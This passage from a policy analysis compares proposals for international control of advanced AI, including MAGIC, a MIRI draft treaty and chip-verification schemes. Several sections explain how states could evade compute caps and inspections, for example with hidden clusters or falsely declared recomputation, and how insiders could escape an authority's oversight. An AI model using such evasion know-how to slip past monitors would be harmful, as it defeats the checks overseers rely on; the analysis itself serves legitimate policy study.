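The nuclear comparison depends on compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that advanced chips resemble nuclear material because they are scarce, physical and countable. The supply of chips is even more concentrated than that of nuclear equipment. Many steps in making AI chips have between one and three manufacturers worldwide, while each type of nuclear equipment under export control has between 6 and 59.

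Large training runs are also hard to hide, because the sites need so many chips and so much electricity. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations), 10,000 times as many as GPT-2. Belfield calculates that another 10,000-fold increase by 2030 would need tens of millions of chips and about five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people uses. He acknowledges that his proposals would make much less sense if developers found ways to build the most capable models with less compute, or to spread the training over many small sites.

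One weakness of the comparison with nuclear weapons is that physics sets the amount of uranium a bomb needs, while better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of AI capability. A trained model is also a file, so a thief can copy it without leaving the kind of shortfall that inspectors would find if a kilogram of plutonium were stolen. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had defences likely to stop a criminal syndicate, let alone a government.

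Advanced AI also differs from early atomic energy in who owns it. In 1946 the US government owned all the large atomic plants and could have handed them to an international body if Congress had agreed. Private companies now train most of the leading AI models, so a government would first need legal power over its own industry.

Inspectors would also struggle to separate civilian from military use. Euratom's inspectors can follow plutonium until a weapons plant starts to process it, because processing is a physical step. But a hospital and an army can run the same AI model unchanged. In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants hoped that nuclear fuel could be denatured, or made unsuitable for weapons, and nobody has an equivalent for AI models.

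Finally, governments in 1946 had seen what happened to Hiroshima, whereas the danger from superintelligence is a forecast that experts disagree about. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 per cent or more. The others gave lower odds, so a reluctant government could cite many experts in its support. But even after Hiroshima, governments failed to agree on international control, and if the pessimists are right, a comparable demonstration of AI's danger might come too late to act on.

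### An AI agency and a chip agreement

In Belfield's design, each government would first require companies by law to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Later it could demand a risk assessment before a run begins, reports on how data centres use their chips, and independent tests before a company releases a model. Eventually companies might need a regulator's approval before each run, as is already required for rocket launches and some biological experiments.

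An International AI Agency would then monitor the national regimes and make them consistent with each other. Like the IAEA, it would share the technology's benefits and check safeguards. Belfield expects it to grow out of the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up to test models. Trial inspections of data centres would come last.

A Secure Chips Agreement, which Belfield compares to the NPT, would give states a reason to cooperate, because only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. Every chip would have its own number in a registry, and auditors would check at random that chips were where their owners said. A country that stopped supervising its AI companies and lost its certificate could no longer import these chips.

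Belfield's proposed agreement asks states to give up fairly little, because their own regulators would still approve or refuse training. The inequality objection is harder to meet, because the agreement would build on American export controls and give countries that make the chips much more say than those that buy them. Countries without enrichment equipment saw the same fault in President Bush's 2004 proposal on that equipment. Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together in a public-private partnership, and he leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase of his plan. China would have good reason to see the arrangement as a way to keep it behind. Once China could make enough good chips of its own, the threat to withhold them would lose its force.

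### A monopoly on advanced training

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose putting all advanced AI development in one international institution. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. MAGIC's members would ban everyone else from training models with more compute than a set limit. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest 10²⁴ FLOP, which by Belfield's figure is about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. Narrow systems, such as software that reads medical scans, would remain legal.

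Members would order cloud-computing companies to block larger runs and check each other's enforcement. They would also keep a directory of AI chips and refuse to sell chips, designs or manufacturing equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest putting the facility in a neutral location such as Singapore and cutting it off from the internet. Its scientists would do compartmentalized work, undergo background checks and face possible prison terms for leaks. They would start with models about as capable as existing ones and try to make them provably safe. They would build more capable models only if that worked, and would otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. The first products would be scientific discoveries, such as new medicines, which every member would share.

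Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large project can keep secrets. It is a bad example because, although the project was kept secret from the public, Soviet spies inside it passed on the design of the plutonium bomb. The theft of an AI model would be worse, since the thief would have the finished product instead of the plans.

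The proposal is closer than the other designs to the Atomic Development Authority of 1946 and has the same attraction: any large training run outside the consortium would be a violation. But Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address political feasibility, and they set no rules for voting, vetoes or withdrawal. They suggest that many states join the moratorium while only a few vetted experts take part in the research. Most members would therefore give up advanced AI in return for a share of the benefits, without seeing how the consortium produced them.

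### A halt led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, drafted an agreement that would ban building superintelligence until researchers knew how to do it safely. The ban would also apply to any international body. Scher and colleagues think it could take decades to learn how to build superintelligence safely.

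The draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. A separate limit of 10²³ applies to further training of existing models. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, were trained with roughly four and five times the 10²⁴ limit. People could keep using such models but could not train new ones with that much compute.

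Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would reach the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week and the prohibited level of 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. At half capacity, which is more realistic, both would take twice as long. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore evade the reporting rule quite easily but would need about four years to reach the prohibited level.

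Those four years explain the most controversial part of the draft, its ban on research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 1.2 × 10²² in four years, and the hidden cluster could then train it in under three weeks. The draft therefore restricts work on more efficient training methods and AI chips, and the restrictions could extend to other approaches to AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and monitor where they work.

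The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other powers. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would run the monitoring and propose rule changes. The two countries would have to agree on every new decision, and either could veto the Technical Body's actions.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the draft, would instead create an agency with a 15-member council. It was published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two of MIRI's leaders. The five permanent members of the Security Council would each have a seat, other states would elect ten more members, and a majority would decide most questions. Neither the United States nor China would have a veto, so other states could outvote both of them to order an inspection. In 1946, Baruch had similarly proposed that no state be able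 to veto sanctions. Scher and colleagues justify the two-country council by saying that it reflects where power over AI lies and allows quick changes.

If a member breaks the rules, the Council may order more monitoring, make it surrender chips or call for sanctions. Any member may also act alone if it has credible evidence that someone is working towards superintelligence in violation of the agreement. These "Protective Actions" are a last resort and range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. The attacker must publish its reasons, avoid harm to civilians where practical and stop once the danger has passed. Other members promise not to retaliate.

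The draft's withdrawal clause uses the NPT's phrase "in exercising its national sovereignty". A member must give 12 months' notice, compared with three under the NPT, and in that time it must remove or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It could still face Protective Actions after leaving, so the ban would in effect still apply to it. This would close the route that North Korea took out of the NPT, but it would also make the right of withdrawal mostly formal. Scher and colleagues also mention stricter options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips.

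They do not expect governments to accept all this at once, so they suggest starting with joint declarations and a promise not to be the first to launch cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The United States and China would then exchange confidential reports on data centres and give notice of large training runs. The limits would come only after that, so neither country would have to stop training before both had some practice in monitoring each other. This is gentler than the American plan of 1946.

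### OpenAI's US-led body

On 13 May 2026, hours before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company would support a global AI body led by the United States with China as a member (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026)). He compared the body to the IAEA and suggested linking the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation with safety institutes abroad (Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S*). The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) lists safety benchmarks, information about risks and coordination on dangerous uses among the body's likely tasks.

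OpenAI described the idea in different ways over the following months. According to Gizmodo, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in June that an international organisation should make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed". On 1 July Altman proposed in the *Financial Times* a forum of governments and independent experts that would set standards and make AI available to countries and companies that followed them (SiliconANGLE (2026)). He said the forum could also govern AI companies and protect them from commercial pressure to race.

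Two weeks later Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, described American state laws as the groundwork for a national standard and then a "US-led global framework". In September, as the UN General Assembly met, OpenAI called for a US-led coalition on AI safety (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*). The coalition's standards would also cover AI that can improve itself (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*). That month OpenAI also promised to advocate for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

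A body that only published standards would take almost no authority from states, while one that could order OpenAI and its Chinese competitors to stop training would take a great deal. None of these statements specifies which of these powers the body would have or how its members would vote. China would also have to join an organisation led by the United States, its main rival. In 1946 the Soviet adviser Dmitri Skobeltsyn expected any atomic authority to be American in practice, and here American leadership is part of the proposal. OpenAI also has a commercial interest, since it would be subject to the standards and was preparing to sell shares to the public when it made the June proposal, as Semafor reported. That interest is a reason to want the missing rules before judging the idea, though it doesn't make the idea wrong.

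| | Agency and chip agreement | MAGIC | MIRI draft | OpenAI's US-led body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What states cede | The choice to leave frontier AI unregulated, if they want to import advanced chips | All training above the compute limit | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, related research, and private control of large chip clusters | Anything from advice on standards to the timing of development |
| Who decides | National regulators, which the agency monitors | The consortium | The United States and China | A US-led forum of governments and experts |
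| Veto | Each national regulator can refuse a training run at home | No rule proposed | The United States and China have one each | No rule proposed |
| Exit | A state without certified regulation cannot import advanced chips | No rule proposed, but outsiders cannot buy AI chips | After 12 months' notice and the surrender of chips, with the ban still in force | No rule proposed |
| Penalty | No advanced chips | Export controls | Sanctions, loss of chips, sabotage or military attack | Possible loss of access to the technology |

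### The five objections to a halt

As written, MAGIC would move more decisions to an outside body, but MIRI's draft is the most demanding of the four proposals because it restricts research and authorises the use of force.

A government would first fear that its rival was cheating. Scher and colleagues admit that keeping the chips makes breakout faster. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their proposal keeps the chips so that people can go on using current AI, and it relies on monitoring and the threat of force to deter a breakout.

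They also argue that the temptation to cheat is an illusion, because everyone loses a race to superintelligence. In Coe and Vaynman's model, this would make the gain from cheating negative, and a government that believed it would hardly need inspecting. But a government that thinks it can control superintelligence and sees an enormous prize would still be tempted to cheat. For the deal to survive, each side has to be confident that the other shares its fear, or that it would catch the other in time.

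The secrecy objection is serious because data centres hold military and commercial information. The draft requires inspectors to report only what bears on the agreement, lets the inspected country approve the inspectors, and limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country. Scher and colleagues list leaks among the drawbacks of their plan, but they may underrate the risk for smaller members, because the Technical Body would have to give everything it learned to the United States and China, unfiltered, to support their own intelligence work. Hans Blix insisted on the opposite rule for his inspectors in Iraq. Under the draft, a company in Seoul or Paris would have to assume that American and Chinese intelligence services could read its file.

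The draft treats states more equally than the NPT in one respect, because the two leading powers would accept the same ban as everyone else. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead. However, the United States and China would still have an advantage in existing models, because their companies could go on running models trained above the limit, while countries without such models could never train equivalents. The two-country council is also more exclusive than the Security Council. Scher and colleagues answer that other states would gain security and access to AI infrastructure, and that most would join once they understood the danger. They suggest sanctions against states that do not join.

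The self-government objection is strongest against the amendment rule. An amendment takes effect once the Executive Council agrees on it, so two governments could change every other member's obligations without a vote in those members' parliaments. In the If Anyone Builds It version, a single member could block an amendment. The head of the Technical Body could also tighten the limits for thirty days without asking anyone. The research ban raises a constitutional problem for the United States, because a treaty cannot override the right to free speech. Scher and colleagues point out that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 already restricted the publication of nuclear research. American courts have never fully settled whether such restrictions are constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an account of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme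 Court could rule. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but see no other way to make a halt last.

The two-country design causes the most trouble in enforcement. Since the Council decides by consensus, it could not find the United States or China in violation unless the accused country agreed, and either could block a challenge inspection of its own sites. The remaining remedy would be an attack by one nuclear power on the other. The Council would also review Protective Actions afterwards, so if the United States bombed a data centre in a third country, it could veto a finding that the attack was disproportionate.

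Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires, and that open rules are better than unspoken ones. Acheson said much the same about the veto in 1946. The argument is less convincing when applied to a country that never signed. The draft cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article concerns armed attacks, and training an AI model is not one. A treaty's members can promise not to complain about each other's air strikes, but they cannot waive that right for a non-member.

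Scher and colleagues list the June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites among the precedents. Inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after those strikes. Bombing a data centre could have a similar effect, since the surviving chips and researchers would probably move to places inspectors could not reach.

### The danger of a captured authority

If MAGIC succeeded, its scientists might after ten years have built AI that could do most human work and reliably follow instructions, and nobody else would be allowed to have anything like it. Whoever gave the instructions could have better weapons, better intelligence and a stronger economy than any government, and the members would have spent those ten years dismantling every possible competitor to MAGIC.

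An international authority over advanced AI could go wrong in several ways. The country where the facility stands could seize it. A coalition of members could take over the governing board and use the technology against the rest. The director and a few senior scientists could stop obeying the board, since they alone would understand the systems and the secrecy rules would keep outsiders from noticing. Even an honest authority could gradually become oppressive if it kept finding new research to forbid and nobody had the power to overrule it.

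People have some protection against bad national rulers because they can vote them out, move abroad or ask another state for help. A world monopoly on the most powerful technology would weaken all these protections. The IAEA has never posed such a danger, because it owns almost nothing and cannot enter a building by force.

Spreading AI facilities among countries, as the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants wanted to do with atomic plants, would protect much less, because a host country that seized its facility would have a working model the same day. Hausenloy and colleagues consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories with separate scientific leadership, which would make it harder for one group to take over. But they admit that it would also make security and control harder, since a thief would have more places to steal from.

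*Taking control* (2023), a companion proposal, claims that MAGIC would give the world democratic oversight of dangerous AI. It might, but nobody has yet written the rules that would make it democratic. Oversight also conflicts with the secrecy the plan depends on, because a parliament cannot supervise research that its own government is not allowed to see.

MIRI's draft avoids the worst form of the problem, because no one would own a superintelligence. The authority it proposes would still have a great deal of power over people. Governments would track chips, watch researchers and punish forbidden work, and some of them would already be authoritarian. A security service could easily describe a dissident programmer as a threat to the agreement. The draft offers asylum to whistleblowers and forbids members to punish them, but it would rely on the accused government to comply.

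Scher and colleagues concede that others could misuse these powers, but argue mainly that the present course is more dangerous. If a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners, they say, between one and ten people could end up controlling it, with little public oversight and perhaps no way to remove them. A halt would leave time to decide who should hold such power. They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research, and that narrow mandates and openness could limit abuse. Hausenloy and colleagues similarly argue that a broad membership would be better than having a few companies make the decisions in private.

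According to this reply, an international authority should be compared with the control that states would actually have without one. Kenya and Portugal have no say today over whether an American or Chinese company builds superintelligence, and refusing an authority would not give them one. If a company builds it and it goes badly, their legal independence will not protect them, and even if it goes well for the owner, they may have to accept whatever terms the owner offers. A vote in an international body could therefore give most states more control over their future than they have now. MIRI's two-country council would not give them that vote, so the reply better supports the 15-member version, although Washington and Beijing would be more likely to accept the two-country one.

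The reply also depends on how likely each danger is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, and that an authority would cut this to 2 per cent but have a 5 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. For a government that thinks the two outcomes equally bad, the authority lowers the total risk to about 7 per cent. If the chance of tyranny is 15 per cent, the total rises to about 17 per cent and the race is safer. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable, which is a good reason to look for alternatives but does not show that a particular alternative is safer. Someone who thinks extinction much worse than tyranny would accept a higher chance of tyranny. A government that doubts superintelligence is possible soon would see a large and certain transfer of power in exchange for protection from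 something that may never happen.

A halt on developing superintelligence is easier to defend than an international monopoly on building it, because officials enforcing a halt could abuse their powers but would not have a superintelligence to help them. That advantage may not last. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored project to develop advanced AI with due caution among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions. If governments reached that stage, they would have to decide who controlled the project, a question that MAGIC's proposal also leaves open.

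## Designs that check compliance while leaving control with states, 2023 to 2026

MAGIC and MIRI's draft would both take decisions about advanced AI away from most governments. Other researchers have looked for ways to let governments keep those decisions and still assure each other that they are honouring an agreement.

### Verification that reveals little

A government can cheat by lying about what its declared data centres do or by leaving something out of its declaration. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND that has not been peer reviewed, therefore divides verification into four questions: whether the declared computing happened as described, whether it obeyed the rules, whether the declared data centres did anything else, and whether the country has chips it never declared. A cheating government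 will exploit whichever question inspectors answer worst, so the weakest of the four checks largely determines how well the whole system works. Before 1991, for example, the IAEA could check what Iraq had declared but not what it had left out.

Baker and colleagues consider only work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for months. Checking anything smaller would mean intruding on ordinary computers.

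*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives rough estimates of how long each verification method would take to prepare. The estimates assume strong political support and an opponent willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating.

| Method | What it can show | What the inspected state exposes | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns AI chips and where they are | The size and location of its computing stock | Under 1 year |
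| Data-centre inspection | That the declared chips are present and stay there | Its buildings and their security | Under 1 year to count chips, under 2 to monitor the exits |
| Limits on links between chips | That a group of chips cannot join a large training run | How it has connected the chips, but no code | Under 1 year |
| Power and network readings | That chips are still doing work the inspectors approved | Its code, temporarily | Under 2 years |
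| Re-running samples of declared work | That a training run happened as described | Models, data and code, inside a jointly guarded data centre | 1 to 5 years |
| Guarantee hardware on each chip | Many technical claims about what the chip did | Little if the hardware is secure, a great deal if it is not | 2 to 5 years |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Violations that staff know about | Whatever the staff reveal | Under 1 year |

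These periods start only when someone funds the work. Baker and colleagues found that most of the specific technical problems were receiving little or no research in early 2025.

Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so a registry could track new chips fairly easily. But millions of older chips are already in use, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them. An enemy could also use a registry to choose targets. Baker and colleagues think states could accept this risk, because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. But those two countries could deter an attack. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) reports that large data centres in the Gulf were attacked in June 2026 because they supported one side's military operations. A country without nuclear weapons might reasonably hesitate to publish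 such a registry.

Inspectors with cameras can confirm that nobody has removed the chips, and managed access could protect other secrets in the building. But inspectors cannot see whether a chip is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Limiting the connections between chips could partly solve this problem, because large training runs pass huge amounts of data among thousands of chips, while a small group of chips can answer text questions by itself. A data centre could arrange its chips in groups of, say, 128, with only slow connections between groups, and inspectors would not need to see any code. However, the limits could also hamper permitted work with images and video, and they would fail if developers learned to train large models over slow connections.

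Sensors outside the chips, such as power meters, provide only indirect evidence of what the chips are doing, which leaves a margin of error. Devices that read the traffic between chips reveal more, but a hostile inspector could use them to spy. Security features inside the chips would provide the clearest evidence, but Baker and colleagues doubt that present chips are secure enough. Replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

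Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models, so a secret project of similar size would have many potential witnesses. Inspectors could limit their questions to an agreed list to protect trade secrets. A government could still limit the number of witnesses by using a small, carefully vetted team, and it would need fewer people as AI took over more of the engineering. Intelligence agencies would provide another check. Under MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would each run an independent verification effort.

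*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is more sceptical. It argues that nuclear inspectors can compare physical measurements with objective standards, but nobody has a comparable test for an AI system's harmful effects before they occur. This is a serious problem for agreements that ban dangerous capabilities, and a smaller one for agreements that limit chips or operations, which inspectors can count. However, such limits only roughly track the danger that governments care about.

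### Checking a compute cap without seeing the model

Suppose two rival countries, A and B, agree that neither will use more than 10²⁶ operations to train any model. Country B declares a data centre with 50,000 chips, each of which performs 10¹⁵ operations a second in practice. In 90 days the chips could perform about 3.9 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly four times the cap, so country A wants evidence of what they were used for.

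Inspectors find 30,000 of the chips in small groups with slow outside connections, so these chips cannot contribute to a large training run. The other 20,000 could still have performed about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations.

B says that these chips trained one model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations. During training, B saved copies of the unfinished model and gave A a fingerprint of each, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the copy. A now chooses a few stretches of the training at random. In a small data centre that both countries guard, computers start from one saved copy, repeat the declared training and check whether the result approximately matches the next copy. A supplies and maintains the computers so that B cannot rig them, while B controls what leaves the building so that A learns only whether the copies match.

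A also has to account for the rest of the chips' time. B says the chips repeated some calculations to save memory, a common practice, bringing the total to 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If B invented the repetition, it had 4 × 10²⁵ operations to spare and could have used them to train the same model further, to a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶, above the cap. The joint data centre therefore has to measure how much work the declared method needs, and power meters have to show that the chips were idle for the remaining time.

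The declared model is 2 × 10²⁵ operations below the cap. If A's methods leave 5 per cent of the capacity of those 20,000 chips unexplained, B could run about 8 × 10²⁴ hidden operations every 90 days and pass the cap in the third such period. To prevent this, the two countries would need very precise measurements or a cap set well below the level they fear. B would check A's data centres in the same way.

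The jointly guarded data centre is the least developed part of this procedure. It needs computers that both governments trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to collect raw evidence of a cluster's activity without such computers, though the countries would still need to check what the evidence meant.

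If these methods work, they largely answer the secrecy objection. They do less to ease the fear that a rival will cheat, since B may have chips it never declared. This problem grows as better algorithms reduce the compute a dangerous model needs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that earlier studies did not assess when such improvements would make verification infeasible. Baker and colleagues doubt that a fixed cap can hold indefinitely and suggest using the time it gains to prepare defences. They leave punishment to others, so proof that B had cheated would not determine who should act.

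### Chips that answer to outsiders

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes hardware that could do much of this checking automatically. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything entering and leaving the chip. These processors could add up the operations on thousands of chips and issue a signed statement that a model had used fewer than an agreed number, without disclosing the exact figure. If someone tried to open an enclosure, the device would erase the secret key it needs to sign statements, and could also destroy the chip.

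Some versions might fit existing chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate that an enclosure that only verified a chip's location would take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Baker and colleagues report that research on the wider idea received $4.1 million in grants in 2024. That is very little for a device that must withstand attack by a major government.

The device could only report what the chip had done, or it could also block forbidden work. Someone would have to set the rules for blocking, and Petrie and colleagues consider candidates ranging from the chip's owner to a group of states. Each processor might also need a software update every three months to keep its chip running.

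If a country's banks, hospitals and army rely on these chips, the states that approve the updates could shut down much of its AI during a dispute, without sending an inspector or a soldier. Those states would hold supranational power even if nobody set up an organisation to exercise it.

Petrie and colleagues see an advantage in this, because even the most powerful states could not easily abandon the agreement, and smaller states could rely on the powerful ones' promises. But they acknowledge that a state able to make its own chips could gradually leave by producing chips without the device. Countries that import all their chips could not leave this way. In one respect this inequality is worse than the NPT's, because that treaty gives every member the same right to withdraw.

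The designers offer several protections, such as requiring major states to approve any new rule jointly and guaranteeing certain uses in a basic set of rules, whatever happens later. Baker and colleagues go further towards meeting the self-government objection by suggesting that each state license its own chips while its rival monitors every licence it issues. The rival would learn about a forbidden project but could not switch it off. This gives up automatic enforcement, which is probably worthwhile if governments would otherwise reject the hardware altogether.

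Governments would also have to trust whoever designed the device. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recall speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They propose joint design, or a pair of processors from rival blocs that must agree before a chip's output can pass. The pair protects each side from false approvals by the other's processor, but either bloc could still lock the chip by making its own processor refuse.

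Factories could also test a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in a thousand and an attacker had altered 1,000 devices, they would have about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of finding at least one. An attacker who altered a single device would escape detection 99.9 per cent of the time. That risk is tolerable if the aim is to stop a huge secret training run, but Aarne and Petrie note that one compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model.

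Even perfect hardware for checking compliance would not remove a state's motive to leave an agreement. Petrie and colleagues calculate that an agreement could be stable if a defector had at most a 75 per cent chance of winning the race, an uncontrolled race carried at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and winning was worth no more than about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance. A simple calculation gives nearly the same limit. If keeping the agreement is worth 1, and defeat and catastrophe are worth nothing, defecting at those limits is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01. A government that valued victory at 2 would expect 1.35 from defecting. The security objection therefore still depends on how much leaders think victory is worth.

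### Certifying national regulators

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed jurisdictional certification, in which an international body would check governments instead of companies. The body would certify that a country regulated AI adequately, and members would restrict trade with countries that had no certificate. Belfield's chip agreement applies the same principle to imports of advanced chips.

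Certification reduces the secrecy problem, because the certifying body could examine a country's laws and its regulator's work without seeing any models. It also leaves the approval of each project with an authority that answers to the country's own legislature. But a regulator may protect a favoured company and may have no power over a secret military laboratory. Certification is therefore weakest against a government that breaks its own rules, which is the violator rivals fear most.

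The members of the Financial Action Task Force agree to apply common standards against money laundering and review each other's compliance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a suggestion to oversee compute in a similar way, which would help countries share information and align their rules without a formal treaty. A bank that wants to send money abroad needs another bank to receive it, and that bank can refuse, so the comparison works best for companies that need foreign customers or suppliers.

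Aviation has a similar point of control, because an airliner has to land in the country it serves, and officials there can turn it away. An AI model used only inside its own country never has to cross a border, but its chips may have crossed one, which is why certification proposals rely so much on trade in hardware.

That reliance makes it harder to tell whether a country has consented freely. Suppose imported chips are worth 10 a year to a country, and the required regulation would cost it 2. If members threaten to stop selling it chips, the country will sign and keep 8, though it had 10 before the threat. Its signature shows only that it preferred the new terms to losing its supply. If members instead offered chips that it could not previously buy, the country would also sign, but it would be 8 better off than before.

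In Krasner's terms, the threat to cut off existing supplies is closer to imposition than to contract. International law is more permissive. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids a treaty obtained through the unlawful threat or use of force, but lost trade does not normally count as force. Consent would be freer if importing countries helped write the standards, could buy from more than one supplier, and had time to comply before any restrictions began.

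The inequality objection would remain, because trade pressure works on countries that import chips but hardly affects a country that makes its own. Verification also tends to treat countries unequally. Scher and Thiergart want fewer countries to hold large stocks of chips so that fewer governments have to cooperate. That would make inspection easier, but most countries would have to rent computing power from the few allowed to keep those stocks.

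### Binding rules only for extreme risks

In July 2026 the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva published a proposal by Stauffacher that would limit what governments must agree on. Binding international rules would cover only loss of human control over the most advanced systems and the misuse of those systems for biological, cyber or military harm. States would cooperate voluntarily on tests, incident reports and technical documents. Each state would keep full control over everything else, including online content, data and industrial policy.

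Stauffacher's proposal is modelled on the response to the 2008 financial crisis. Governments agreed on extra capital and closer supervision for banks whose failure could endanger the world's financial system, without adopting a single banking law. They chose those banks by size and by judgements about how much others depended on them. For AI, Stauffacher would combine a threshold of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ training operations with evidence that a model's abilities were well beyond those of earlier models. The compute threshold is 100 to 1,000 times higher than the limit in MIRI's draft, so it would affect far fewer developers.

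Stauffacher draws too much from the banking comparison. The Basel Committee writes international banking standards but cannot make law, and national authorities decide how to apply the standards. The committee is a good precedent for voluntary cooperation on a narrow subject but a weaker one for a binding treaty. The great powers also compete less fiercely over bank capital than over military technology.

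To answer the inequality objection, Stauffacher would make access to AI part of the same bargain. Richer states would help others adapt open models, share regional computing centres and pay for the electricity and training they need. He thinks most countries would otherwise see the rules as an attempt to "pull up the ladder", and he warns that the NPT's promise of peaceful technology disappointed many of its members. His emphasis on early, funded help is sensible, but providing open models could conflict with the binding rules, because nobody can recall an open model if later work shows that people can use it to make weapons.

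Stauffacher's plan also asks the new UN scientific panel to review the threshold. The panel's mandate is civilian, so unless governments changed it, the panel could not examine military misuse, one of the dangers the binding rules are meant to cover. The plan names no inspectorate and no authority to punish violations. Limiting a treaty's subject makes the self-government objection much weaker, because legislatures would lose control over very little. It does not help with cheating, secrecy or enforcement, which are hardest to handle in the one area where Stauffacher wants binding rules.

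### Deterrence instead of an institution

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on deterrence instead of an international authority. A state doesn't have to sign anything and remains legally free to build what it likes, but it knows that a rival may retaliate if a project becomes threatening enough. Baker and colleagues also include sanctions, cyberattacks and physical attacks among the possible responses to a treaty violation, and they hope the threat alone would be enough.

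This approach is attractive because rivals do not have to agree on a constitution, a voting rule or a team of inspectors. Fear of each other could still make governments cautious even if they refuse every other design in this area. The approach also avoids one weakness of MIRI's two-country council, in which an accused country could veto a finding against itself.

A state would find it hard to know when to attack a rival's project. Suppose the project would do the state 100 units of harm if it succeeded, and attacking it would do the state 30. The state gains on average from attacking once it thinks the project has more than a 30 per cent chance of succeeding. At that threshold, seven out of ten attacks would hit projects that would have failed anyway. Better information would reduce these mistakes, so a state relying on deterrence would still need much of the verification that deterrence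 was supposed to replace. An attack might also achieve nothing if the project were a file that its owner had already copied elsewhere.

Petrie and colleagues treat the same kind of pre-emption as a danger that an agreement should prevent. They warn that fear of one country's growing lead in AI could drive its rivals to destabilising military action, which is Fearon's commitment problem again. The threat of such action gives the leading state a reason to slow down, but also to hide its AI project and finish quickly.

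Deterrence preserves the decision-making power of states strong enough to threaten others. A weaker state keeps its legal sovereignty, but a rival could destroy its data centres without a hearing or a vote. The secrecy objection still applies, because spies would collect the information that inspectors might have gathered under agreed limits.

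## How governments have answered, 2025 to December 2026

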